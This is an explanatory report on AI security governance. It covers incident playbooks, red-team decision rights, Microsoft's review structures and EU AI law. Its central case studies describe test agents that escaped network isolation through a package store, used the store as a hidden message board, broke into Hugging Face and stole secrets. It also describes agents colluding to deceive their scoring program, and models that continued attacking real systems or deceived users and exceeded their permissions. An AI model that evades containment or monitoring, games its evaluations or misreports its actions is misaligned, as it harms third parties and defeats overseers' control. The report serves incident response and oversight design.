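Its playbook for poisoned memory covers much of what Ruflo's customers needed. The firm isolates the suspect memory, sends a snapshot to analysts, compares the entries with earlier harmless ones, and deletes or relabels the bad ones. If the attack has changed how the agent plans its work, the firm resets or retrains the agent. But the playbook starts when a monitor flags a suspicious entry. After a flaw like Ruflo's, a firm should examine the memory even if no monitor has flagged anything.

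The sample playbook for prompt injection is weaker. It scans only for known attack templates, then suspends the session, filters the document or disables the agent, alerts the security team and records the incident. It has no step for revoking credentials or telling affected customers, though the coalition's playbook for stolen cloud credentials has both. A firm with an email assistant should combine the two playbooks, because a successful injection against the assistant may well expose credentials and customer data.

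CISA has worked with companies on an AI Security Incident Collaboration Playbook, which covers how developers, providers and users of AI systems share information. Sharing matters because each may hold only part of the evidence about an incident, as Hugging Face and OpenAI found in July 2026.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which runs a widely used website for sharing AI models and datasets. The test, called ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards switched off, in an environment meant to have no internet access. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* also supports the date of the 16 July disclosure.

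| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet. Around this time, an OpenAI team sees an agent using an unapproved message board. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to ExploitGym but decide the test need not stop. |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken administrator control of the package store. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber evaluations. |
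| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is responsible. |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to stop the test. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly. |

The main safeguard that failed was network isolation. Agents had no direct connection to the internet, but they could reach the package store to install software, and the store could reach the internet. The store had flaws that nobody knew about, and many agents shared the same credential for it. METR adds that the store wasn't designed to keep its users' activity separate. Agents could therefore use it to exchange messages as well as to reach the internet.

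OpenAI's monitoring produced warnings. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, responders correctly found that agents were using the store as a message board and as a route through the network. On 5 July, the leaders in charge of incident response still didn't understand why the messages mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as OpenAI missing several warnings and failing to act on them. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

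The response on 5 July was good by the usual standards. OpenAI took the store offline, preserved its contents, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaws it had found. It reported the vulnerability to the store's developer the next day. But within a day of the evaluations resuming, agents had found new ways to leave messages and reach the internet. Many of the agents ran on a research model that was partly trained while the earlier message board and internet access existed, so rebuilding the store couldn't remove what the model had learned. The coalition recommends tracking which user inputs enter later training data, and it makes sense to track incident records in the same way.

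On 19 July, agents running a different model found a signing key and tools that earlier agents had left in the store, and used them to regain administrator access. The stored files acted much like a poisoned memory, because they carried one agent's work into another agent's session.

The alert that day came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the test at 17:37, over five and a half hours later. Meanwhile, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from one of OpenAI's own systems. It isn't unusual for a team to take five hours to work out what an alert means, but a person stealing secrets by hand would probably have obtained fewer in that time.

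Neither company could identify the source of the attack alone. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), and had reported the attack to law enforcement. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the files its agents had saved. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face about the credentials, Hugging Face had already replaced two in response to the attack, and its investigation had found the address of OpenAI's package store.

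By 23 July, OpenAI had reported that it had shut down all work involving that family of models, and it later halted the main model's training. On 29 July it found and shut down another copy from that family. An inventory of model versions is therefore useful during an incident as well as in threat modelling.

OpenAI now plans to monitor models' reasoning and actions wherever they can use tools. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This may be the most valuable change, because it makes pausing the default. On 27 June, the test continued because nobody saw sufficient reason to stop it. OpenAI also says the new monitoring would have alerted its staff more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the judgement after it knew what to look for.

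### METR's investigation

OpenAI invited three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. Over six days at OpenAI, they found that roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. Many agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they worked together to find a way to deceive the program that scored them. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, not to steal the answers.

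The investigation was independent within limits. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the dates under investigation and could remove non-public information, but METR says nothing important to its conclusions was missing, except where its report notes otherwise. The investigation didn't cover the agents' behaviour in May, the effectiveness of the safeguards or OpenAI's planned changes. METR's work is therefore strong evidence about how the agents cooperated but doesn't confirm OpenAI's claims about its new monitoring.

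The investigators also had trouble with the evidence. The records gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them. Most records were missing small parts, and METR estimates that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. There was far too much text for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which made errors that sometimes went unnoticed for a while. An ordinary firm won't face records on this scale, but it can avoid having to estimate times by recording when every tool call happens.

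### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own cyber evaluations. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that six of 141,006 test runs had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Four of those runs affected the same organisation, and the other two affected one organisation each.

IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of live data and continued after recognising that the system was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that reached 15 systems in the hour it was available. An internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

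Anthropic suspended all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, told the affected organisations on 27 July and disclosed the incidents on 30 July. Two of the organisations hadn't noticed anything, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. Anthropic had designed the exercises as attacks on fictional systems. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the internet access to a misconfiguration in an environment run by a third party.

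Android Authority's *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic distinguishes its own containment failure, a misconfiguration that left the network open, from the OpenAI case, in which models exploited an unknown flaw to escape. The distinction matters for prevention because a simple connection test could have revealed the open network, whereas guarding against an unknown flaw takes several independent barriers. It matters less to the organisations that the models broke into. The misconfiguration also does not explain why one model stopped at a real system and another kept going.

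In a separate case, which UK AISI reported on 4 August, the testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and it took a series of unauthorised actions online. The test required a connection, so the testers needed to limit what the model could do online rather than isolate it.

### Contractors and late warnings

Cyber evaluations are unusually likely to cause incidents, because testers tell a capable model to attack something, switch off its safeguards and repeat the test thousands of times. Six of Anthropic's runs caused incidents, or about one in 23,500. The total doesn't show how many runs had access to a real system, so this isn't the rate at which Claude attacks one when it has the chance. But a rare failure can still happen several times in a large programme, so test environments need the same inventories, monitoring and emergency switches as products.

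When an outside contractor builds the test environment, each side can more easily assume that the other has checked the network. The coalition divides responsibilities between companies that provide AI systems and those that use them, but a company that builds test environments doesn't clearly fit either role. The contract should state who checks the isolation before each batch of tests, who watches the agents, who can stop them and who warns anyone they harm. The environment should automatically attempt to connect to the internet before the model starts, and shut down if the connection succeeds. According to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, Anthropic carried out its review with the security company Irregular, which called for closer cooperation across the industry.

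How soon a victim hears about an incident depends on how long the responsible company takes to discover it and then to tell anyone. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, nine days after the break-in began. Anthropic notified organisations within four days of suspending its tests, but the earliest incidents had happened about three months before. Legal deadlines that start at discovery would barely have shortened either delay. Regular searches of old test records would have helped more, and Anthropic's review shows that this can be done on a large scale.

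Companies affected by an incident are easier to warn if they publish a security contact that someone monitors. They may also learn from other companies' incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. METR wants developers to track such cases systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones.

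### Laboratory incidents and ordinary products

In these cases, the harm came from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own tests, not from an outside attacker, so each company could end it by stopping its tests. A firm whose email assistant is under attack can't do this, because it doesn't control the attacker. Hugging Face couldn't know whether it was facing a test, so it was right to respond as it would to a criminal.

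These incidents can't show how often an ordinary product would attack somebody else's systems, because the testers had asked the models to hack and safeguards were off. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was also an unreleased one trained to be highly persistent. OpenAI reports that, in its own preliminary experiments, its production software and instructions cut attacks on out-of-scope systems to less than 1% of the earlier level. That is encouraging, but the experiments covered one coding product, and a firm that gives a rented model different instructions and tools can't assume the same reduction.

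The incidents also aren't evidence of whether an email assistant will resist prompt injection. The OpenAI agents were using unauthorised means to pursue a task their own testers had set, rather than following an attacker's instructions hidden in a document. A filter for hostile emails would therefore have been of little use.

The lessons from the response failures are easier to apply elsewhere, because those failures depended less on the models. Staff saw a warning and let the test continue, important information didn't reach the people in charge, and stolen credentials remained where other agents could find them. The same things can happen at a firm with one email assistant and two engineers. If an alert shows strange outgoing messages on a Saturday night, the engineer on call needs to know whether they may stop the assistant from sending email without asking anyone.

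## Who tests, who fixes and who can stop a release

A decision right is the authority to settle a question without asking anyone. An on-call engineer has one if the firm lets them switch off a live feature. The firm also needs decision rights before a release, for when a tester says a product is unsafe and the person who wants to ship it disagrees.

### One disputed finding

Suppose the firm behind the email assistant wants to launch a feature that replies to known contacts without asking the user. A week before launch, the red team shows that an email from a contact's hijacked account can make the assistant include the user's private emails in its reply. The attack works in 6 of 300 attempts.

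The product owner, who is responsible for what the feature does and when it ships, objects that an attacker would first have to take over a contact's account. The firm has also promised the feature to a large customer. The red team replies that a typical user has hundreds of contacts, any of whom could have their account taken over. The two sides agree on the facts but disagree about whether the risk is worth taking.

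The product security engineer, who works with the product team on design, reproduces the attack and rates it. On Microsoft's severity scale, an injection that steals another user's data without any action by that user is critical. The firm's security researchers say more training would take months and still let some attacks through. The engineer proposes a simpler fix: ordinary code that asks the user to confirm any reply containing text from another email. It would take two weeks to build and annoy some users.

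The responsible-AI office looks at harms to people, including those that involve no security breach. It points out that some customers are clinics, so a leaked email might contain a diagnosis. Legal and privacy staff check what the firm's contracts promise and whom it would have to notify after a leak. The chief information security officer (CISO), who is responsible for security across the firm, compares the flaw with the firm's other risks. Finally, the release board, which approves launches, hears both sides.

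The board can wait two weeks for the fix, delay the launch with no new date, or accept the risk. Here it should probably wait for the fix, because closing a critical flaw is worth a two-week delay. If the only fix took six months, the board might reasonably launch the feature for a few customers who have agreed to the risk, and exclude clinics.

### Who may overrule whom

The dispute is much easier to settle if the firm has assigned the decision rights in advance. This division would suit a medium-sized firm:

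| Role | What it decides | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|
| Product owner | Which features to build and which adequate fix to use | Release board |
| Product security engineer | The severity rating | CISO, with written reasons |
| AI red team | What its report says | Nobody, though others can attach a reply |
| Security research | Its assessment of how well a defence works | Nobody, though others can commission another test |
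| Responsible-AI office | Which uses need extra review, and on what conditions | Release board |
| Legal and privacy | Whether a launch would break a law or contract | Nobody inside the firm, though the chief executive can seek a second opinion |
| CISO | Whether to block a launch on security grounds | Chief executive, in writing |
| Release board | Whether and to whom the product ships | Chief executive, who must inform the directors |
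| Internal audit | Which past decisions to examine | The directors' audit committee |

The red team has no veto in this scheme because it knows how an attack works but not what a delay would cost, and because a veto would expose it to constant pressure to soften its reports. But without a veto, a product owner could ignore its findings. A sensible compromise is for a critical finding to block the launch automatically until the release board has considered it.

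*From Battlefield to Boardroom* (Janssen, 2026) proposes that managers may correct factual errors in a red team's report but may not delete, soften or rewrite its findings. If managers refuse the testers access to something, the testers can report the refusal as a finding. Janssen, of the firm Apparens, designed these rules for red teams that question a company's AI strategy, not its products, and says nobody has yet tested the design in practice. The rules also suit product testing, because a product owner has much the same reasons to edit a report.

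Internal audit has no say in the launch, because it would otherwise have to review its own decision later. Many more people should be able to stop a live product than to restart it. If an engineer mistakenly turns off the assistant's ability to send mail, the firm loses an evening of service, but turning it back on too early could expose every customer.

### What a risk acceptance should contain

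The person who accepts a risk shouldn't be the one who gains most from the launch. A product owner can accept a minor flaw, but a critical one needs someone who also answers for the damage. For a limited launch of the reply feature, the record might read:

> A hijacked contact can obtain private mail. This succeeded in 6 of 300 attempts, so the true rate could be about 4%. The CISO accepted the risk for 50 named customers, none of them clinics. The rejected alternative was a confirmation step, which would delay the launch by two weeks. The acceptance expires after 30 days or when the model version changes, and the decision reopens early if anyone reports a leak or the feature gains access to more data.

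The expiry date keeps a temporary exception from becoming permanent. Janssen similarly wants a board's decision to state the conditions for reconsidering the matter. Internal audit can also use the record to easily count the accepted risks that have expired while the product is still running unchanged.

### How Microsoft divides the work

Microsoft has published the fullest account of these roles. According to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), a board committee oversees the responsible-AI programme. Below it, a Responsible AI Council of senior executives holds quarterly oversight meetings, which the company's president and chief technology officer lead jointly. Employees called responsible AI champions help their product groups apply the company's rules.

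The Office of Responsible AI writes those rules and reviews sensitive uses, according to Microsoft's *Artificial Intelligence overview*. It also works with the AI red team to define categories of harmful content, Bullwinkel and colleagues report, so the testers don't have to decide what counts as a harm. The red team identifies risks, and the product teams have the staff and budget to fix them.

Who does the testing depends on the risk. Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) says that a central red team, independent of the product teams, tests models and products designated as high risk. For the rest, the product teams generally do their own red teaming, and Microsoft reviews the results before launch.

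This qualifies a broader claim by Yonatan Zunger, Microsoft's deputy CISO for AI. In a 2025 interview published by Microsoft, he describes his team's work as including "thoroughly testing and vetting every piece of generative AI software" that Microsoft releases. Both accounts can be true if, for most products, vetting means checking someone else's test results. A customer who hears that Microsoft has vetted a product would need to ask whether the team tested it or checked someone else's results.

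Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI can require changes to a product. Smart Impression, a feature that drafts the summary section of radiology reports, went through the office's sensitive-use review because a wrong summary could affect a patient's treatment. As the reviewers required, the product team left the feature off by default and prevented drafts from being filed without a radiologist's sign-off. Microsoft then tried the feature with more than 100 radiologists before a wider release.

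Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends email and manages calendars, also needed a sensitive-use review. The reviewers and the red team identified the main risks, and the product team ran its own evaluations and added safeguards. The agent must ask before it sends or changes anything, unless the user gave permission in the original request. Microsoft reports "a higher degree of resistance" to attacks but gives no success rates. One of the cases Willison collected was a way for Cowork to email the user's own inbox without approval, so the review doesn't guarantee that every unapproved action is blocked.

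Microsoft also promises to pause the development and deployment of a highly capable model if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently reduce. This is a stronger commitment than a review, but it covers only certain severe risks, such as help with weapons or major cyberattacks. For ordinary products, Microsoft's publications describe the reviews in much more detail than the right to overrule them.

A release decision can involve two companies. In 2023, Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board, according to Futurum Group's *Microsoft’s AI Safety Policies*. If a model reached agreed capability thresholds, the board reviewed it before its first release or before its use in other products. Most firms that rent a model have no such influence over their supplier, so their release boards can only decide whether to adopt a new version.

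### Central, embedded and mixed teams

A company can put its security testers in one central team, embed them in product teams or combine the two. Each choice has costs:

| Structure | Independence | Product knowledge | Speed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | High, since its managers don't depend on the launch | Low at first, so testers spend time learning the product | Slow when many products need testing at once | Products share scarce specialists |
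| Embedded | Low, since testers report to the person who wants to ship | High | Fast, and early enough to change the design | Each product needs its own specialist |
| Mixed | Depends on who controls the embedded testers' pay and who hears their objections | High for routine work | Fast for routine work, slower for high-risk products | Both kinds of staff, plus time spent on coordination |

Microsoft uses a mixed structure for its security leaders as well as its testers. According to SecurityWeek's *CISO Conversations*, the company introduced 14 deputy CISOs during 2024. Each reported to the company's CISO and, where relevant, to the head of a product or service. Large banks have long had a similar role, with separate security officers for lines of business such as retail banking.

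When a specialist who knows the product reports to both the product head and the CISO, both hear about the same risks. But the arrangement doesn't specify what happens when the two disagree. Mark Russinovich was both the deputy CISO and the chief technology officer of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. He knew the product extremely well, but he was judging the risks of a technical direction he helped set. Janssen would treat a review as compromised if the same party both argued for a plan and tested it.

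Russinovich told SecurityWeek that a security leader who alienates colleagues becomes ineffective. This is a fair argument for putting security staff close to product teams, because engineers are more likely to bring problems to someone they trust. But working closely with a team can also erode a tester's independence, since a tester who has to work with the same people next month may hesitate to delay their launch. A company can reduce that pressure by letting embedded testers take objections straight to the CISO.

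Dividing the work too finely also causes problems. Zunger warns that when a security team calls something a privacy problem and the privacy team calls it a security problem, nobody fixes it. The remedy is for one person to own each finding until someone else explicitly takes it over.

A mixed structure makes the most sense for a company with several products. Product teams can test routine changes themselves, while an independent team tests anything that can move money, send private data or affect someone's health. The company also has to check how teams classify their own products, because a team in a hurry has a reason to call its product low risk. Microsoft asks employees a few factual questions, uses the answers to assign requirements automatically, and runs quality checks on the result. It is harder to understate risk when answering a factual question, such as whether the product can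 send email, than when judging how risky the product is.

### How research reaches a product

Security research helps customers only if product teams use it. In February 2026, Microsoft set out SDL for AI, an extension of its secure development lifecycle that combines research with policy, standards, enablement (tools and training), collaboration between disciplines, and continuous improvement. Microsoft argues that a checklist of requirements doesn't work well for AI. It wants engineers to have clear examples and reusable patterns, and to help write the requirements.

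Memory poisoning shows how these parts can work together. Once researchers have demonstrated the attack, a policy requires protection for memory, and a standard specifies a design pattern for it, such as storing the source of every entry. Engineers get a component that implements the pattern and training in when to use it. Designers, who traditionally had little to do with the SDL, decide how users can see and delete what the agent remembers. After an incident, the team revises the pattern.

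Microsoft is a partial example of this path. Its red team has built up expertise in memory poisoning, and the company's new threat-modelling methods for agents cover that attack. More than 3,000 engineers attended workshops on the methods, so the material reached well beyond the research group, though attendance doesn't show that the engineers' designs improved.

Building a defence into a shared platform can spread it faster than training product teams to implement it. Microsoft's security researchers developed spotlighting, a technique that helps a model distinguish trusted from untrusted text, and the company now offers it in Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. Product teams can use it there without reading the research, but the defence is probabilistic, so some attacks may still succeed.

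Secure defaults require even less of product teams. If a new agent starts without permission to send mail, nobody has to remember to remove that permission. An engineer who wants the agent to send mail has to add it, and a reviewer can ask why. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification lets developers write rules for which tools each agent may use and under what conditions, so several products can share one set of rules.

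Test tools also let a product team check for a flaw long after the red team has moved on to other work. IT Brief Australia describes RAMPART, a Microsoft tool that turns red-team findings into repeatable tests. ASSERT, an open-source tool, turns a written description of how an agent should behave into tests.

A drawback of sharing components is that a weakness in one affects every product that uses it. When Microsoft built its image generator MAI-Image-2, it reused the basic safety filters from the previous version. This saved work, but any gap in those filters would have carried over. The team also reviewed more than 2,000 new images by hand. When Microsoft confirms a problem in one AI service, it opens companion cases for services that use similar models. A company needs a reliable inventory to do the same.

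Research can also reveal flaws in the testing tools. Microsoft's social scientists found serious problems with common red-team metrics and with using LLMs as judges, and concluded that these methods can produce unreliable findings about safety. A flawed scorer in a shared tool would mislead every team that relied on it.

### Too many releases for the reviewers

Microsoft held pre-release reviews for nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026. Its red team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025, or about one for every 25 reviews. This ratio is only a rough guide to how much the red team tested, because the periods overlap only partly and one operation can cover several features. Even so, most releases must depend on other kinds of testing.

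The red team's workload grew about 1.5-fold in a year. Sensitive-use cases rose more slowly, from 396 in 2024 to more than 450 in the year to June 2026. More than 30% of the recent cases involved agents or similarly autonomous systems, which probably take longer to assess than chatbots.

Delays grow sharply as a review team approaches full capacity. Suppose requests arrive at random, an average of λ per week, and one team can complete an average of μ per week, with some reviews taking much longer than others. A standard model of queues gives the average time from request to result:

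> average time in weeks = 1 / (μ − λ)

If the team can complete five reviews a week and receives four requests, the average turnaround is one week. If requests rise by 20% to 4.8 a week, average turnaround rises to five weeks, because the team works at the same speed but has almost no spare time to recover from a difficult case.

A product owner who expects a five-week wait has good reason to ask for a lower risk rating or a narrower test. Managers can hire more reviewers, but people with the right skills are scarce and need time to learn the products. Managers can also cut the number of reviews done by hand. Microsoft's advice on running the SDL at scale is to automate checks where possible and keep human reviews for the most critical products and situations.

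Centralising reviews can also save effort. Microsoft's *7 takeaways from a year of building generative AI responsibly* says a central process for evaluating and approving releases made it easier to find vulnerabilities across its products. One reviewer who sees the same flaw in three products can ask for one shared fix. But every release then depends on the same group, so a shortage of reviewers delays releases across the company.

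A company can also limit a release to what its evidence covers. Microsoft first offered Copilot Health, which answers questions about users' medical records, to selected adults in the United States because its pre-release research had covered that group. A small first release puts fewer people at risk while the company learns more, but it doesn't protect those people, so it's a poor substitute for fixing a known critical flaw.

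### OpenAI's shelved release

Some companies did stop work after the summer of 2026. On 28 September, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model deceived users more than its predecessor did, sometimes went beyond its permissions, and didn't always report its actions accurately.

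Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI paused the release after weighing the new model's greater persistence with difficult tasks against the risk of unsafe or unauthorised actions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

The day before its developer conference, OpenAI gave up a planned launch because of safety test results, even though it had strong reason to show something new. This is good evidence that safety tests can stop a commercially important release at the company. The press accounts don't say who made the decision or whether OpenAI had set the standard before it saw the results. Both matter for the next release, because a company can quietly lower a standard it hasn't written down.

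Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI credit but argues that a private company shouldn't decide whether to release a potentially dangerous product. This objection is strongest for the few models that could harm people who never chose to use them, and much weaker for ordinary products, because no outside body could easily take over thousands of routine decisions a year. Even for frontier models, an outside decision-maker would need the company's test results and staff who understood them.

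OpenAI also stopped some of its own experiments. On 20 September, an agent in training got around the limits on its internet access. According to Mint, monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. That was faster than its response in July, but well over its planned 30-minute limit for unresolved serious alerts. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had added further precautions.

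OpenAI was stopping its own work, as Anthropic was when it suspended its cyber evaluations in July. A product company that pulls a feature also has to deal with customers who depend on it, so the company should decide in advance who can pull a feature and what customers will get instead.

Google tests new Workspace defences by comparing results with and without them. For more routine decisions, these tests would show a release board what a fix achieves, but someone still has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

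### A company without a red team

A small firm can't fill nine roles, but it can keep the important ones separate. Suppose a founder and two engineers make the email assistant. The founder acts as product owner. The engineer who didn't build a feature spends two days attacking it, and either engineer can stop a launch or switch off a live feature. If the founder disagrees, an outside adviser or investor hears the case before the product ships. The founder can still win the argument, but has to put the decision in writing.

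Most of the firm's effort should go into limiting what the product can do, since that takes less specialist knowledge than measuring how well a model resists attack. Microsoft's *Developing Responsible Generative AI Applications and Features on Windows* advises developers to release features gradually, plan a response for each high-priority risk, and build in ways to turn a feature off and to block people who misuse it. Three people can do all of this and also run free tools such as PyRIT overnight, though someone has to read the results.

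An outside test is worth paying for before the product first gains a dangerous ability, such as sending mail without confirmation. A small company will get more from a week of testing at that point than from a general test every year. If it can't afford the test, it can leave that ability out of the product.

Many larger companies are underprepared too. In a 2026 Cisco report, covered in Help Net Security's *Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments*, most organisations planned to use AI agents but only 29% said they were prepared to secure them. Cisco sells security products, and the article gives no sample size. The organisations also judged their own readiness, so the figure is better evidence of low confidence than of how many could withstand an attack.

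### Does the structure make products safer?

There is very little evidence that one structure leads to safer products than another. Microsoft's figures cover the number of reviews, tests and training sessions, not the harm they prevented. The company said in 2025 that it didn't regard a rise in sensitive-use cases as a sign of success. The interviews by Ren and colleagues show how managers can weaken a red team, but not how much a better reporting line would help.

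Comparing companies wouldn't settle the question either, because a company with a large central red team probably also has more money, better engineers and more attackers. Its products might have more publicly known flaws simply because more people look for them.

A company that sends only high-risk products to its central team could compare that team's testing with testing done by others more fairly by looking at products near the line between high and low risk. Products just above the line should be similar to those just below it, except in who tested them. The company could compare what share of each group were found to have a serious flaw within a year of launch, provided that someone searched both groups equally hard.

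If 20% of products tested by their own teams had a serious flaw, and central testing cut that to 10%, the company would still need about 200 products in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A red team that runs 100 operations a year, only some of them on products near the line, would take many years to reach that number. Several companies would have to pool their results, using the same definition of a serious flaw.

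## What the law requires of security teams

Laws for AI products impose broad duties, such as assessing risks, resisting attacks and reporting incidents. No law sets a maximum attack success rate for an email assistant, for example, so the security team has to turn these duties into tests, controls and deadlines. A firm's duties depend mostly on what its product does, where its customers are and whether it trained the model.

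Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that, under the EU's AI Act, a provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. The firm behind the email assistant is therefore the provider of that system, even though it rents the model. Its business customers are deployers. The model supplier is the provider of a general-purpose model and has separate duties.

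The Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* describes two groups of these systems. The first is AI that acts as a safety component in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. The second is AI for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement. An assistant that summarises and sends mail is in neither group, but if the firm sold a version that ranked job applicants, that version would be in the second.

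### What applies now and what the EU has postponed

Most duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. Days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The new dates don't depend on when the standards appear, so Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another extension.

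As of December 2026, these are the main EU duties for security teams:

| Duty | Who is bound | Applies from | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55: test and protect the most capable models | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| AI Act, Article 5: new bans on sexual images | Providers and deployers of any AI system | 2 December 2026 | €35 million or 7% |
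| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14: report exploited flaws and severe incidents | Manufacturers of connected hardware and software | 11 September 2026 | €15 million or 2.5%, from 11 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Articles 9 and 15: risk management, robustness and cybersecurity | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses; 2 August 2028 for regulated products | €15 million or 3% |
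| AI Act, Article 73: report serious incidents | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 on paper, but see below | Set by national law, or €15 million or 3% where the EU's AI Office supervises |

Turnover means worldwide annual turnover. The limit is normally the higher of the two figures, but for smaller companies, the AI Act's limit on fines over high-risk systems is the lower one.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives the article's start date as 2 August 2026, which the Omnibus didn't change. But the Omnibus did postpone other rules, including those that determine which systems are high-risk. It also exempts high-risk systems already on the market by the new dates, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The most natural reading is that Article 73 applies to hardly anyone yet, though no court has confirmed this.

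### Duties already in force

Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Providers must evaluate their models, including through documented adversarial testing, and assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also protect the models and the infrastructure they run on, and report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Providers therefore need a red team, protection for model weights and a reporting procedure. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

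A product firm that rents such a model doesn't become its provider. It might if it retrains the model, but the Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest a threshold of a third of the computing power used for the original training, and ordinary fine-tuning uses far less.

The newest duty makes some jailbreaks a legal problem. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned systems built to make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban also covers systems built for other purposes if such output is foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical changes, and if the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. The provider must account for foreseeable misuse and correct misuse it learns about. The European Union lists refusal training, output filters and abuse detection as possible safeguards, and says that whether they are adequate depends on the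 state of the art.

The security team for an image generator should therefore treat a jailbreak report of this kind as urgent, even if the company's bug bounty excludes harmful content. It should also keep evidence that the safeguards worked against attempts to get around them. The team needs legal advice before it tests for child abuse material, because the Omnibus allows legitimate red teaming only where national law provides a defence.

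The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) affects many more product firms, because it covers connected hardware and software with or without AI. *EU Cyber Reporting Obligations Take Effect on September 11* (Ravia and Hammer, 2026) explains that a manufacturer must report any actively exploited vulnerability in its product and any severe incident that affects the product's security. It sends these reports to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*. The Irish NCSC's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* confirms that this duty began on 11 September 2026.

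A vulnerability counts as actively exploited when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. A red team's finding or a researcher's demonstration doesn't trigger the reporting deadlines. Once the manufacturer knows of active exploitation, it has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide, the final report on a vulnerability is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. For a severe incident, it is due within a month of the 72-hour notification.

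The reporting duty also covers products that have been on the market for years, including ones the manufacturer no longer supports. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* notes that manufacturers must report the exploited flaws they learn about in old products but don't have to search for them. This could reward firms for not looking. The penalties are also weak for now because the CRA's article on fines, like most of the law, applies only from December 2027.

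The EU's Cyber Resilience Act generally doesn't cover a product that runs entirely in a web browser. It does cover an online service that is part of a product customers install, if the product can't perform one of its functions without the service. A firm that sells both a desktop app and a web version may therefore have to report an attack on the app but not on the web version.

### High-risk duties from 2027

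David C's example of a CV containing a hidden instruction shows what the high-risk rules will require. Recruitment is an Annex III use, so a firm that sells a CV-scoring tool must comply from December 2027.

Article 9 requires a risk management process throughout the product's life. The firm has to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimate them for both the intended use and foreseeable misuse. It must also add risks it discovers after release, and adopt measures until the residual risk is acceptable. A threat model for the CV tool would therefore need an entry for hidden instructions. The people harmed would be the applicants who lost their places to someone who cheated, so an estimate of the firm's own financial loss wouldn't satisfy Article 9.

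The firm must also test the tool against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it set before seeing any results, which gives its release threshold legal force. The firm chooses the number, but an authority can ask why it chose 5% rather than 0.1%. A signed risk acceptance helps to show who made the decision, but it doesn't make the risk legally acceptable.

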